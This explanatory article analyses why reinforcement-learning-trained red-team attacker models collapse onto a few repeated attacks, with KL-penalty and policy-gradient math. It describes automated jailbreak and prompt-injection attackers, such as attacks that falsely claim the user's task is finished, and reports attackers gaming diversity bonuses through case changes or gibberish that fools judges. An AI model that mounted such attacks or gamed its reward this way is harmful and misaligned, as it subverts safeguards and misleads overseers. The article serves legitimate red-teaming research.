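# Why attacker language models trained by reinforcement learning collapse onto a few repeated attacks

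## How a language model is trained to attack another

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before anyone else exploits them. For a language model (a program that continues or answers text), this means writing prompts that draw out replies the developer wants to prevent, such as insults, private data or instructions for a crime. People first wrote these prompts by hand, and many still do, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers began to use a second language model to write them. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) did this at DeepMind against a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and collected tens of thousands of offensive replies.

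The attacker, or red-team model, writes prompts for the target model, which some papers call the victim or the defender. A third model, the judge, scores the target model's reply, and that score is the attacker's reward. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's prompts that the judge counts as successful.

A language model can attack another without special training. Perez and colleagues gave their attacker the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue from there, half a million times. Of the questions it wrote, 3.7% drew an offensive reply from the target model. To raise that share, they used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

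*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes one full pass through such a training loop. The attacker receives 96 harmful goals from a public benchmark and writes 16 attacks for each, a total of 1,536. The target model answers every attack, and the judge marks each answer 1 if it fulfils the goal and 0 if it does not. A program then compares the 16 attacks on each goal, and an update to the attacker's parameters raises the probability of the attacks that succeeded and lowers the probability of those that failed. The updated attacker writes the next 1,536 attacks. Tava ran this cycle 24 times. The attacker never receives an example of a good attack that it did not write itself, so it gets no reward for a strategy it never tries, however well that strategy would have worked.

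The same attack may succeed and score 1 on one try, then fail and score 0 on the next, because a target model usually picks its words partly at random. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an attack's reward as its average score over the target model's possible replies. Training can only estimate this average from a sample of replies.

### Why one attack that always works is not enough

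Unlike a criminal, who needs only one working attack, a tester wants to find all of them, because developers use the findings to decide what to repair. In DeepMind's announcement of their work, Perez and colleagues list several ways a developer can respond to a failure: block a phrase, delete the training text that the model was reciting, add an example of good behaviour to the chatbot's instructions, or train the model to make the harmful reply less likely. Finding the same failure a thousand times leads to only one repair. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, describe this in terms of coverage, meaning that the target model has not been tested thoroughly if the attacker misses many of the prompts that trigger bad replies.

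Developers also use the attacks as training data for the target model, and there is some direct evidence that a higher success rate does not lead to a better defence. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or email that an AI agent will read. They trained two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the same 560 tasks. Against one target model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. They then trained separate versions of that model to resist each attacker's successful attacks. The version trained on PISmith's attacks fell to the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks on 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the version trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data gave the weaker defence in three of the four combinations of target model and training method. But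 the test set had only 40 tasks, and only the first gap is large enough to rely on, since the gaps in the other three combinations amount to one or two tasks each.

Training on the reward tends to narrow the attacks. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, converted attacks into embeddings (lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with more similar meanings) and measured the average distance between attacks on the same goal. In three runs, that distance fell to 61–63% of its value before training, while the median share of training attacks that succeeded rose from about 4% to about 40%. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trained the attacker and target model together, reports the same tendency and warns that it may leave the target model weak against unfamiliar attacks.

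More successful attackers can also be more varied. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) compared several trained attackers and found that the more successful ones also appeared to write more diverse attacks. However, the untrained model's successful attacks were on average slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers.

### Policy, advantage, KL divergence and entropy

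A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. The attacker therefore defines a probability distribution over all the texts it could write. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy, written π.

The advantage of an attack is how much better it scored than the policy's average, the definition that Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, use. Tava's loop computes it within each group of 16 attacks on one goal:

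A = (r − r̄) / (σ + ε)

r is the attack's reward, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

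Four algorithms that turn such signals into updates appear in this literature:

- REINFORCE, the simplest, changes the log-probability of each sampled text in proportion to its reward, usually after subtracting an average.
- A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and takes the gap between actual and predicted reward as the advantage. Perez and colleagues used it.
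- PPO (proximal policy optimization) also limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. Hong and colleagues used it.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without a critic and takes the advantage from a group of texts written for the same prompt, as in the formula above.

Most attackers also train under a penalty for straying from their starting point. The measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a reference model π_ref, normally the attacker as it was before reinforcement learning, it is

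KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(x) · ln[π(x) / π_ref(x)]

with the sum running over all texts x. Suppose there are only two possible attacks, A and B. The reference model writes each half of the time, and the trained policy writes A 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the policy writes nothing but A, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69, and it can go no higher in this example. These figures take the average under the trained policy, which makes them reverse KL. Forward KL takes the average under the distribution that the policy is compared with, here the reference model. It gives 0.51 for the 90/10 policy, and for the policy that has dropped B altogether it is infinite.

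Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(x) · ln π(x), measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. The even split has an entropy of 0.69, the 90/10 policy 0.33, and a policy that always writes A zero. When the reference model is perfectly even, as it is here, entropy and reverse KL always sum to ln 2, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. A real language model gives some texts much more probability than others, and the KL penalty pulls the attacker towards that distribution, even where it is narrow.

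Hong and colleagues write the full training objective as reward minus penalty:

J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

E[r] is the expected reward, averaged over the texts that the policy writes, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Perez and colleagues added the penalty to stop the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-scoring text, while Hong and colleagues explain it as a way of keeping the prompts close to natural language. *SAGE* (2026) states the same objective for reasoning problems whose answers a program can check, with a reward of 0 or 1. Much of the theory comes from work on such problems, where a correct solution corresponds to a successful attack.

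### Expected reward is indifferent to variety

Without the penalty, the objective is the average reward of the attacks the policy writes, so it can never exceed the reward of the best single attack. For example, if two attacks succeed 90% of the time and a third succeeds 60% of the time, a policy that always writes one of the strong attacks has an expected reward of 0.9, as does any mixture of the two. A policy that uses all three equally has an expected reward of 0.8. Always writing the highest-scoring attack is therefore optimal, and if several attacks tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is equally good.

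*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that when the reward is 0 or 1, expected reward doesn't favour a varied policy over a narrow one if both write only successful texts. Expected reward is then the total probability that the policy gives to successful texts, so it reaches its maximum of 1 whether the policy repeats one such text or spreads its probability over a million. The theorem allows collapse, but something outside the expected reward has to explain why training ends at narrow policies so often. Exact ties are also rarer for attackers than the theorem supposes. When the target model's answers vary randomly, one attack may work 90% of the time and the next best 89%, and the policy that maximises expected reward then writes the first attack every time.

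When policies earn equal reward, the KL penalty determines which scores highest. Suppose A and B both always succeed and β is 0.1. The even policy scores J = 1, the 90/10 policy about 0.96, and the policy that writes only A about 0.93. The even policy scores highest only because the reference model was even. If the reference model had written A nine times in ten, the 90/10 policy would have scored highest. The penalty thus preserves whatever variety the reference model had. On planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling without a KL penalty, and that the penalty preserved some of it but lowered accuracy in training.

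### Three things that go by the name of collapse

Collapse, or mode collapse, means the policy concentrates on one or a few attacks even though others also work. Papers use the term for three different outcomes, and a measurement that detects one can miss another.

The plainest form of collapse is repeated wording, which can be caught by counting shared words. When DeepMind's attacker trained under the weakest of its KL penalties, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), the attacker normally earned a bonus for differences among the prompts in a batch, and without that bonus it fell into a very narrow set of prompts.

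An attacker can also repeat the same strategy in different words. PISmith and RL-Hammer both include incentives for varied text, yet He and colleagues concluded that both kept rephrasing a few ways of overriding the user's instruction, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. They also report that RL-Hammer's developers had found it earning its diversity bonus by changing letter case or putting irrelevant text in front of the same attack. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that their attacker did well on the usual diversity measures while relying on a rather small set of tactics.

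An attacker can use the same attack for every harmful goal. Tava found that attacks became more similar during training, both within and across goals, and that one dominant pattern spread across goals. Comparing attacks only within a goal cannot detect this repetition across goals, because an attacker might write sixteen quite different attacks on one goal and reuse them on the next with the nouns changed.

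The text the attacker reads before it writes partly determines which of these outcomes is possible. Perez and colleagues started their attacker from the same short text every time, and Kwon and colleagues also use one fixed instruction. Under a fixed prompt, the attacker can keep earning full reward by repeating a single text. Beutel and colleagues give the attacker a different goal each time and use a separate yes-or-no test of whether the reply met it. The subject of the attacks then has to vary, because an attack that extracts advice on one crime earns little when the goal names another. The attacker can still reuse the same tactic, and since one set of parameters writes for all the goals, a tactic that works for one spreads easily to the rest. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* found that training on a single goal produced simpler attacks and more reward hacking,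 meaning high scores for something other than the intended failure.

### Candidate causes and the evidence on each

Four explanations for collapse are in circulation, and they are compatible with one another.

One explanation is that the objective causes the collapse. A narrow policy can still have a high expected reward, as the arithmetic above shows, and according to *SAGE* the usual reverse KL penalty strengthens the reference model's existing preferences and suppresses what it seldom wrote. The evidence is derivations of the optimal distribution, which is the policy that would maximise J exactly, and DeepMind's experiment with three strengths of the KL penalty.

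Another explanation is that the updates cause the collapse. The attacker learns from its own samples, so an attack it already writes often is reinforced more often than an equally good one it rarely writes. Lochab and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues both derive this feedback, and *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that REINFORCE and GRPO without a KL penalty, given small enough steps, end with all the probability on one choice. These results are for simplified models with few possible outcomes, and none of the three papers trained an attacker.

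The third possible cause of collapse is a loss of entropy. As a policy's entropy falls, it samples fewer new attacks and so is less likely to find an alternative to the ones it repeats. Researchers have tracked entropy during PPO and GRPO training, mostly on reasoning tasks, but it is hard to tell whether falling entropy causes collapse or only accompanies it.

The judge and the target model may also contribute. Kwon and colleagues point out that classifiers of toxic text give gibberish arbitrary scores of 0.2 to 0.3, which can trap an attacker in producing nonsense. A target model may also have one weakness that is much easier to exploit than the others. Tava's record of the training loop is the most direct evidence on this, because it includes a run in which the target model never changed. Comparisons of published attackers cover a wider range of systems, but those attackers usually differ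 in several respects, so it is hard to attribute a difference in variety to any one respect.

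## Theory of the training objective and its optimal attacks

For any given reward, reference model and β, a single policy maximizes the training objective J, and we can derive it exactly in a few lines of algebra. A perfectly trained attacker would become this policy, so its shape shows how much of the collapse comes from the objective itself.

### Deriving the optimal distribution

Both terms of J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) are averages under the policy, so they fit into a single sum over all texts x:

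J(π) = Σ π(x) · [ r(x) − β · ln( π(x) / π_ref(x) ) ]

Since r(x)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm once −β comes out of the bracket:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(x) · ln[ π(x) / ( π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) ) ]

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Call its actual sum Z and divide by it:

π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Writing the denominator as Z · π*(x) and taking Z out of the sum gives

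J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The term β · ln Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. J is therefore highest when π equals π*, and any other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π*. In the earlier example of two attacks that always succeed, the even policy scores β · ln Z, which is 1, and the 90/10 policy scores about 0.04 less, which is β times its divergence from π*.

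*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof line by line, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as Bayesian inference, which revises a prior distribution to fit new evidence. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the weight of the evidence for text x, and π* is the revised distribution.

The penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), measures how far the attacker has moved from its starting point. A different divergence, KL(π‖π*), measures how far the attacker still is from the solution, and it appears nowhere in the training code. Both are reverse KL. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows that the gradient of J is exactly −β times the gradient of KL(π‖π*), so maximizing J is the same as minimizing KL(π‖π*). The weight β scales that gradient and also determines the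 shape of π*.

### Reward gaps and starting odds

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. It cancels, however, when one attack's probability is divided by another's:

π*(x₁) / π*(x₂) = [ π_ref(x₁) / π_ref(x₂) ] · exp( (r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / β )

The optimal odds between two attacks are their odds in the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap.

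If the reference model writes two attacks equally often and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, the optimal attacker writes the better one e^(0.1/β) times as often as the other. That is about 7 times as often at β = 0.05 and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues also use a reward gap of 0.1, with β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting. At that value the ratio exceeds 10^43.

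| β | Odds for a reward gap of 0.1 | Odds for a reward gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.001 | more than 10^43 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |

If two attacks' success rates differ by one percentage point, a tester would want to know about both, but at β = 0.001 the optimal attacker writes the weaker one about once for every 22,000 times it writes the stronger one.

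The best attack's share of the output depends on how many other attacks compete with it, as well as on its odds against each one. Suppose one attack scores 1.0, a thousand others score 0.9, and the reference model writes them all equally often. At β = 0.05, the best attack makes up only 0.7% of the optimal attacker's output because the others so heavily outnumber it. At β = 0.01, it makes up 96%. Lowering β has narrowed the optimum from a broad distribution to nearly a single text, although each attack still works as well as before.

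The KL penalty may also be weaker than a paper's reported β suggests. GRPO divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation. If half of a group scores 1.0 and half scores 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.05, so the gap of 0.1 becomes a gap of 2. If the KL penalty enters the loss separately, without the same division, the effect on that group is like using a β twenty times smaller.

When two attacks earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so the optimal attacker keeps the reference model's odds between them. An attack that is 1,000 times rarer than another stays 1,000 times rarer, whatever the value of β. Suppose 4% of the reference model's attacks succeed, and that one successful attack makes up 1% of its output and another 0.001%. With a small β, the optimal attacker drops nearly all the failures and produces each successful attack about 25 times as often, so the common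 one rises to 25% of the output and the rare one to 0.025%. In a sample of 1,000 attacks, a tester would see the common one about 250 times and would probably never see the rare one.

The optimal attacker's successful attacks, however, are exactly as varied as the reference model's. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* had found this result for the special case of several equally good options and one bad one, and also proved that training without a KL penalty ends on one choice. At the optimum, the penalty can strengthen existing preferences, as *SAGE* describes, only when the dominant strategies also score higher. An attacker that begins with varied, equally rewarded successes and ends up repeating one of them has moved away from π*.

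Lowering β can make a rare attack more likely than a common one if the rare attack has a higher reward. Setting the odds to 1 gives the β at which the two are equally likely. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the options have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model produces the weaker one about 6.7 times as often. The two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.132. When they trained a small policy on this problem, its preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The better option leads by only 1.8 to 1 at β = 0.10, but by about ten billion to one at β = 0.01, so the weaker option almost disappears.

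Some training setups also add an entropy bonus, with weight η, to keep the policy spread out. The optimal distribution is then proportional to π_ref(x)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(x)/(β+η)). With β and η both at 0.05, odds of 1,000 to 1 under the reference model shrink to about 32 to 1, and the odds produced by a reward gap of 0.1 fall from 7.4 to 2.7. Using the entropy bonus alone would remove the reference model from the formula, and with it the only term that favours fluent text. At η = 0.1, a fluent attack that scores 1.0 would then be only about 1,100 times likelier than any single gibberish string that a toxicity classifier arbitrarily scores at 0.3, and there are vastly more than 1,100 such strings.

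### Where the "mode-seeking" explanation applies

Many people explain collapse by saying that reverse KL is "mode-seeking", meaning that minimizing it makes a model settle on one peak, or mode, of a probability distribution and ignore the others. Here, a mode would be an attack, or a family of similar attacks, with high probability.

*MaD-RL* (2026), which trains models to match a known target distribution, notes that reverse KL is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an output the target excludes, while forward KL is infinite if the policy gives no probability to an output the target includes. Reverse KL therefore penalizes producing wrong outputs, and forward KL penalizes omitting correct ones.

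This matters when the policy is too simple to match the target. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single-peaked bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL places the curve over one peak. Minimising forward KL spreads it across both peaks and the low-probability region between them.

A small example with attacks shows the same effect. Suppose the target distribution gives 49.75% to each of two attacks and 0.5% to a third that seldom works, and the policy can take only two shapes: an even split into thirds, or 98% on one of the good attacks and 1% on each of the others. Minimizing the reverse KL selects the narrow shape, which scores 0.63 against 1.13 for the even one. Minimizing the forward KL selects the even shape, since its value is 0.38 and the narrow shape's is 1.60.

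A policy that can set all three probabilities freely would copy the target, which makes both divergences zero. GX-Chen and colleagues show this with a policy that has a separate adjustable probability for each option. After complete training, the policy reproduces both peaks, whichever divergence it minimises. So if a fully flexible attacker is narrow after complete training, π* must be narrow.

A language model can in principle represent almost any distribution over texts, because the probability of each token can depend on everything before it. GX-Chen and colleagues count language models as flexible for this purpose, which is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a large network. All texts share one set of parameters, so raising the probability of one attack also changes the probabilities of others, and an attacker with few trainable parameters may behave more like the bell curve.

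The mode-seeking explanation also applies before training has finished, because an attack that the attacker never samples provides no training signal of its own. Tava's training loop produced 36,864 attacks over 24 updates. An attack whose probability stayed at one in a million would have had less than a 4% chance of appearing among them.

The KL penalty includes a correction for attacks that the policy has dropped. Suppose the reference model writes an attack 1% of the time and the policy's probability for it has fallen to one in a million. The penalty then adds 9.2β to the attack's reward, which is a large bonus of 0.46 at β = 0.05. But the attacker gets this bonus only when it writes the attack, which at that probability would happen about once in 650 batches of the size Tava used. A run can therefore stop at a narrow policy far from π*, especially since the updates amplify whatever the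 attacker already samples.

### The case that the objective specifies collapse

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that under common settings the objective often has no varied solution, even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. When rewards differ and β is low, the exponential factor concentrates π* on the outputs with the highest reward. When rewards are equal, π* keeps any imbalance in the reference model, whatever the value of β. The version published at the ICLR conference, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), adds that this happens "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

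Their standard for variety is demanding because it requires every high-reward text to have a high probability. A reference model that strongly prefers one successful attack fails this standard before training begins. Only their argument about reward gaps describes a loss of variety among successful attacks.

They also reject the common proposal to replace the penalty with forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). Some attackers may already be using it by accident, since GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that GRPO estimates the forward divergence when its designers meant the reverse. With a forward penalty, the optimal distribution is

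π_fwd(x) = β · π_ref(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to 1. Equal rewards again leave the starting odds unchanged.

With unequal rewards, the result depends on how common the attacks were before training. If two attacks with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 each make up half of the reference model's output, the forward penalty favors the better attack much less strongly than the reverse penalty does. At β = 0.01, the odds are about 20 to 1 under the forward penalty and 22,000 to 1 under the reverse penalty. But a real reference model writes any particular attack very rarely. Suppose each of the two makes up one millionth of its output, everything else fails, and β is 0.05. The reverse penalty's optimum gives 88% to the better attack and 12% to the other. The forward penalty's optimum gives 95% to the better attack, nearly all of the remaining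 5% to failures, and about one in two million to the attack that scores 0.9, which is less than it had before training. The forward penalty weights each text by how often the reference model writes it, so losing a rare attack barely increases the penalty.

The belief that forward KL covers every peak applies to minimising forward KL towards a target, but GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with a forward KL penalty does not do this for any fixed target. Minimising KL(π*‖π) directly would require training on texts drawn from π*, which nobody can sample exactly. Collecting successful texts and fine-tuning the model on them is a rough approximation.

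The first experiments trained small policies over 100 options for 3,000 steps each. At low β, the policies collapsed onto the highest-reward option. At high β, they covered more of the good options but also chose more bad ones.

They then trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to output 1 or 2 at random. Either answer in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. With the ordinary KL penalty, β from 0.001 to 0.03, and several random seeds, all but one run ended up giving only one answer. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the model had preferred before this training.

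This result supports the weaker claim that the objective does little to prevent collapse. It is poor evidence that the objective specifies collapse, because with equal rewards π* should keep both answers in their starting proportions. The runs that didn't settle on 1 ended on the answer that was less likely under the untrained model. π* never favours that answer, so something in the updates must have taken those runs there. The objective did little to prevent this, because J falls by only β · ln 2 when a policy drops one of two answers that are equally likely under π*. That is 0.02 at β = 0.03, about the same as two extra failures in a hundred attempts, and 0.0007 at β = 0.001.

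To fix the problem, GX-Chen and colleagues rescale the reward. Each text above a quality threshold receives a bonus of β log(p_max/p), where p is the text's probability under the reference model and p_max is the highest such probability among the good texts in the batch. The bonus exactly cancels the differences in reference probability, so the new π* gives all good texts the same probability. With this bonus, many runs on the integer task produced 1 and 2 almost equally often and still learned the format.

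The gains on more realistic tasks were smaller. On open-ended chat questions, ordinary GRPO hardly reduced the number of distinct answers (3.96, against 4.01 for the untrained model, with standard errors of about 0.25), so there was little collapse to fix. The rescaled reward gave 4.14 with a reverse penalty and 4.62 with a forward one. But when diversity was measured by meaning, answers became less diverse under every method, including the rescaled reward. In a drug-design task, the rescaled reward found about 4% more unique high-scoring molecules at the lower of two score thresholds, while the molecules' broad structural variety stayed about the same or fell slightly.

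None of these experiments trained an attacker, and the rescaling might cause problems in that setting. The bonus is largest for the texts to which the reference model assigns the lowest probability, so a nonsensical string that happens to fool the judge would get a higher reward than a fluent attack. The new optimum also spreads probability evenly over texts, and each rewording of the same trick counts as a separate text.

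### Why non-zero probability does not prevent collapse

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) starts from the same formula and reaches the opposite conclusion. Juneja and colleagues train one model to insert errors into steps of mathematical solutions and a second model to detect them. The first model earns a reward when the second accepts a wrong step as correct, so it acts much like an attacker. Both models train with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus.

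Their proof assumes that the reference model gives every possible text a non-zero probability. π*(x) is then a positive number multiplied by an exponential, which is also positive, and divided by Z, so every text has a non-zero probability under π*. They conclude that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution", where a distribution's support is the set of outcomes with non-zero probability.

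The optimal distribution gives every attack a non-zero probability, but that probability can be too small to matter. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the weaker attack has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.01. The entropy is about 0.0005, compared with 0.69 for an even split, and a tester who collects a thousand attacks has less than a 5% chance of seeing the weaker one. At β = 0.001, the weaker attack's probability falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

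A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with a function that always returns positive numbers, so every text it could write has some probability, with or without a KL penalty. Collapsed and varied attackers therefore both have full support. For example, the DeepMind attacker that put the same word in 78% of its questions still gave a non-zero probability to every question without it.

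Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates near the highest-reward options as the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero. GX-Chen and colleagues treat this same dependence on β as the cause of collapse, so the two groups agree on the mathematics but differ over what counts as collapse. Juneja and colleagues' proof describes only the optimum, and they say in a footnote that they do not claim their training reaches the equilibrium between the two models. Removing the entropy bonus from training lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by about 4 percentage points, but accuracy does not measure how varied the inserted errors were.

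Sinha and colleagues are more accurate when they write that the KL penalty "merely opposes" the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. To keep the odds between attacks scoring 1.0 and 0.9 within 3 to 1, β has to be at least 0.09. A stronger penalty also makes the optimal attacker fail more often, especially against a well-defended target model. If only one in a million of the reference model's attacks succeeds, the optimal attacker succeeds about 6% of the time at β = 0.09. At β = 0.05 it succeeds more than 99% of the time, but the odds between those two attacks rise above 7 to 1.

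## Theory of policy-gradient updates and the first successful attack

The optimal distribution cannot explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' runs on the integer task ended on a single answer, so the cause must lie in the path training takes. REINFORCE, A2C, PPO and GRPO are all policy-gradient algorithms, which change the policy in small steps. Each step depends on what the attacker is writing at the time.

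### An attack's probability multiplies its own update

The simplest model of training treats the writing of an attack as one choice from a list. Each attack i has an adjustable number z_i, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k)

Raising one logit makes that attack more likely and all the others less likely. Sinha and colleagues analyse this model for training that follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, Σ p_k·r_k, in infinitely small steps, so that luck plays no part. When z_i rises, ln p_i changes at the rate 1 − p_i and every other ln p_k at the rate −p_i. Weighting these changes by each attack's probability and reward gives the gradient:

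∂J/∂z_i = p_i·r_i − p_i·Σ p_k·r_k = p_i·a_i

Here a_i is the advantage, the attack's reward minus the policy's average. Since ln(p_i/p_j) equals z_i − z_j, the odds between two attacks follow

d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

where t is training time, meaning the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

The factor p_i comes from sampling, since each copy of an attack in the batch pushes its logit up. If two attacks have the same advantage, the logit of the more common one therefore grows faster. Lochab and colleagues derive the same drift for GRPO, where the expected change per step in the log-odds between two correct answers is proportional to the gap between their probabilities.

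### Two attacks that always succeed

Suppose attack A starts at 2% of the output, attack B at 1% and everything else at 97%. A and B always succeed, and the rest never does. This example is not in Sinha and colleagues' paper, but the figures below are calculated from their equation, with everything else counted as a single option.

When a share s of the attacks succeeds, both A and B have an advantage of 1 − s, the failure rate. The quantity exp(−z_A) then falls at the rate (1 − s) / Σ exp(z_k). The same expression holds for B, so exp(−z_B) − exp(−z_A) never changes. The sum of the three logits never changes either, because the products p_k·a_k always add up to zero. These two constants tie the ratio R = p_A/p_B to the success rate:

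R² − 2R + 2/R − 1/R² = 24.25 · s / (1 − s)

| Share of attacks that succeed | A : B | Share of A | Share of B | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 : 1 | 2% | 1% | 0 |
| 50% | 6 : 1 | 43% | 7% | 24 |
| 90% | 16 : 1 | 85% | 5% | 32 |
| 99% | 50 : 1 | 97% | 2% | 80 |
| 99.9% | 157 : 1 | 99.3% | 0.6% | 540 |

The optimal distribution under a KL penalty would keep the ratio of A to B at 2 to 1 throughout. B's probability still rises at first, because probability moves from the failures to both attacks. It peaks at about 7.4%, when 63% of attacks succeed, and then falls as probability also moves from B to A.

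Late in the drift, going from 99% to 99.9% takes almost six times as long as the whole run up to 99%, because the advantage of a success is close to zero. From then on, the ratio grows with the square root of training time, so a tenfold increase takes a hundred times as long.

GRPO speeds this up by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which multiplies every update by the same factor, so A and B pass through the same ratios faster. With very large groups, going from 99% to 99.9% would take only about 1.3 times as long as everything before it. With small groups, the slowdown returns because most groups contain no failure and so produce no update. At 99% success, this happens in 85% of groups of 16. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) names this loss of signal and warns that loss curves and accuracy look stable while it happens.

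### Whether the collapse is inevitable

Sinha and colleagues call the collapse "inevitable" under expected return, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy regularization or optimization algorithm. Their equation supports a narrower claim. If every option scores the same, every advantage is zero, so the exact gradient is zero and the policy does not change. The probabilities of A and B diverge only because 97% of the output initially fails.

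As the leading attack becomes more probable, its advantage shrinks, because the policy's average reward rises towards the attack's own. Sinha and colleagues argue that the leader's update keeps growing with its probability "even if" its advantage stays constant, but that condition can't hold. The shrinking advantage matters most when some attacks succeed more often than others. Suppose attack A succeeds 60% of the time and starts at a probability of 2%, while attack B always succeeds and starts at 1%. A's update is larger at first (0.0116 against 0.0098), so its lead over B grows. Once A dominates, the average reward is close to 0.6, A's advantage is close to zero and B's is 0.4, so B overtakes A.

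When one attack is best, training with exact softmax gradients converges to that attack alone. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) covers this case. The remaining shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, but convergence can take very long if the best attack's probability becomes tiny along the way.

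The choice of algorithm matters too. The natural policy gradient is a variant that corrects for how strongly each logit affects the policy. Its exact update adds the reward itself to each logit, without the factor p. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that this is equivalent to a standard model from evolutionary game theory, which multiplies each option's probability at every step by an exponential of its value. The log-odds of two attacks then change at the rate r_i − r_j, so A and B stay at 2 to 1 all the way to 100% success. The abstract of Sinha and colleagues' paper describes this law, but their theorem derives the one with the factor p.

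The theorem covers only expected reward. A KL penalty adds the opposing force that Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. In the A/B example, with the starting policy as the reference model, the reward raises the log-odds by 0.0095 per unit of time when 99% of attacks succeed. At that point, a penalty with β = 0.05 lowers them by about 0.010, which is enough to stop the drift, while a penalty with β = 0.001 lowers them by only 0.0002.

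Once attacks stop failing, only the penalty's pull still moves the odds, and they drift back towards 2:1. At β = 0.05, the odds take about 220 units of time to fall from 50:1 to 5:1, nearly three times as long as they took to climb without a penalty. At β = 0.001, they take about 11,000. A run can therefore stop with almost every attack succeeding and the odds still far from their optimal value.

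### What the batch leaves out

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a batch of samples instead of computing it exactly, and an attack missing from the batch gets no reward. An attack with a probability of 0.001 is absent from about 94% of batches of 64. If other attacks in those batches succeed, their probabilities rise, and the missing attack's probability falls because the probabilities must sum to 1.

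Lochab and colleagues write that a solution cannot recover once its probability is well below 1/K, where K is the number of samples. That claim is too strong for an attack whose probability holds steady. At a probability of 0.001, the attack would still appear in about six of every hundred batches of 64 and earn full credit each time. It disappears for good only if its probability falls faster than those rare appearances can raise it.

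The KL penalty does not solve this problem, because its effect also depends on sampling. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the same limit in image generators. When they trained one with GRPO, the region its outputs covered shrank steadily.

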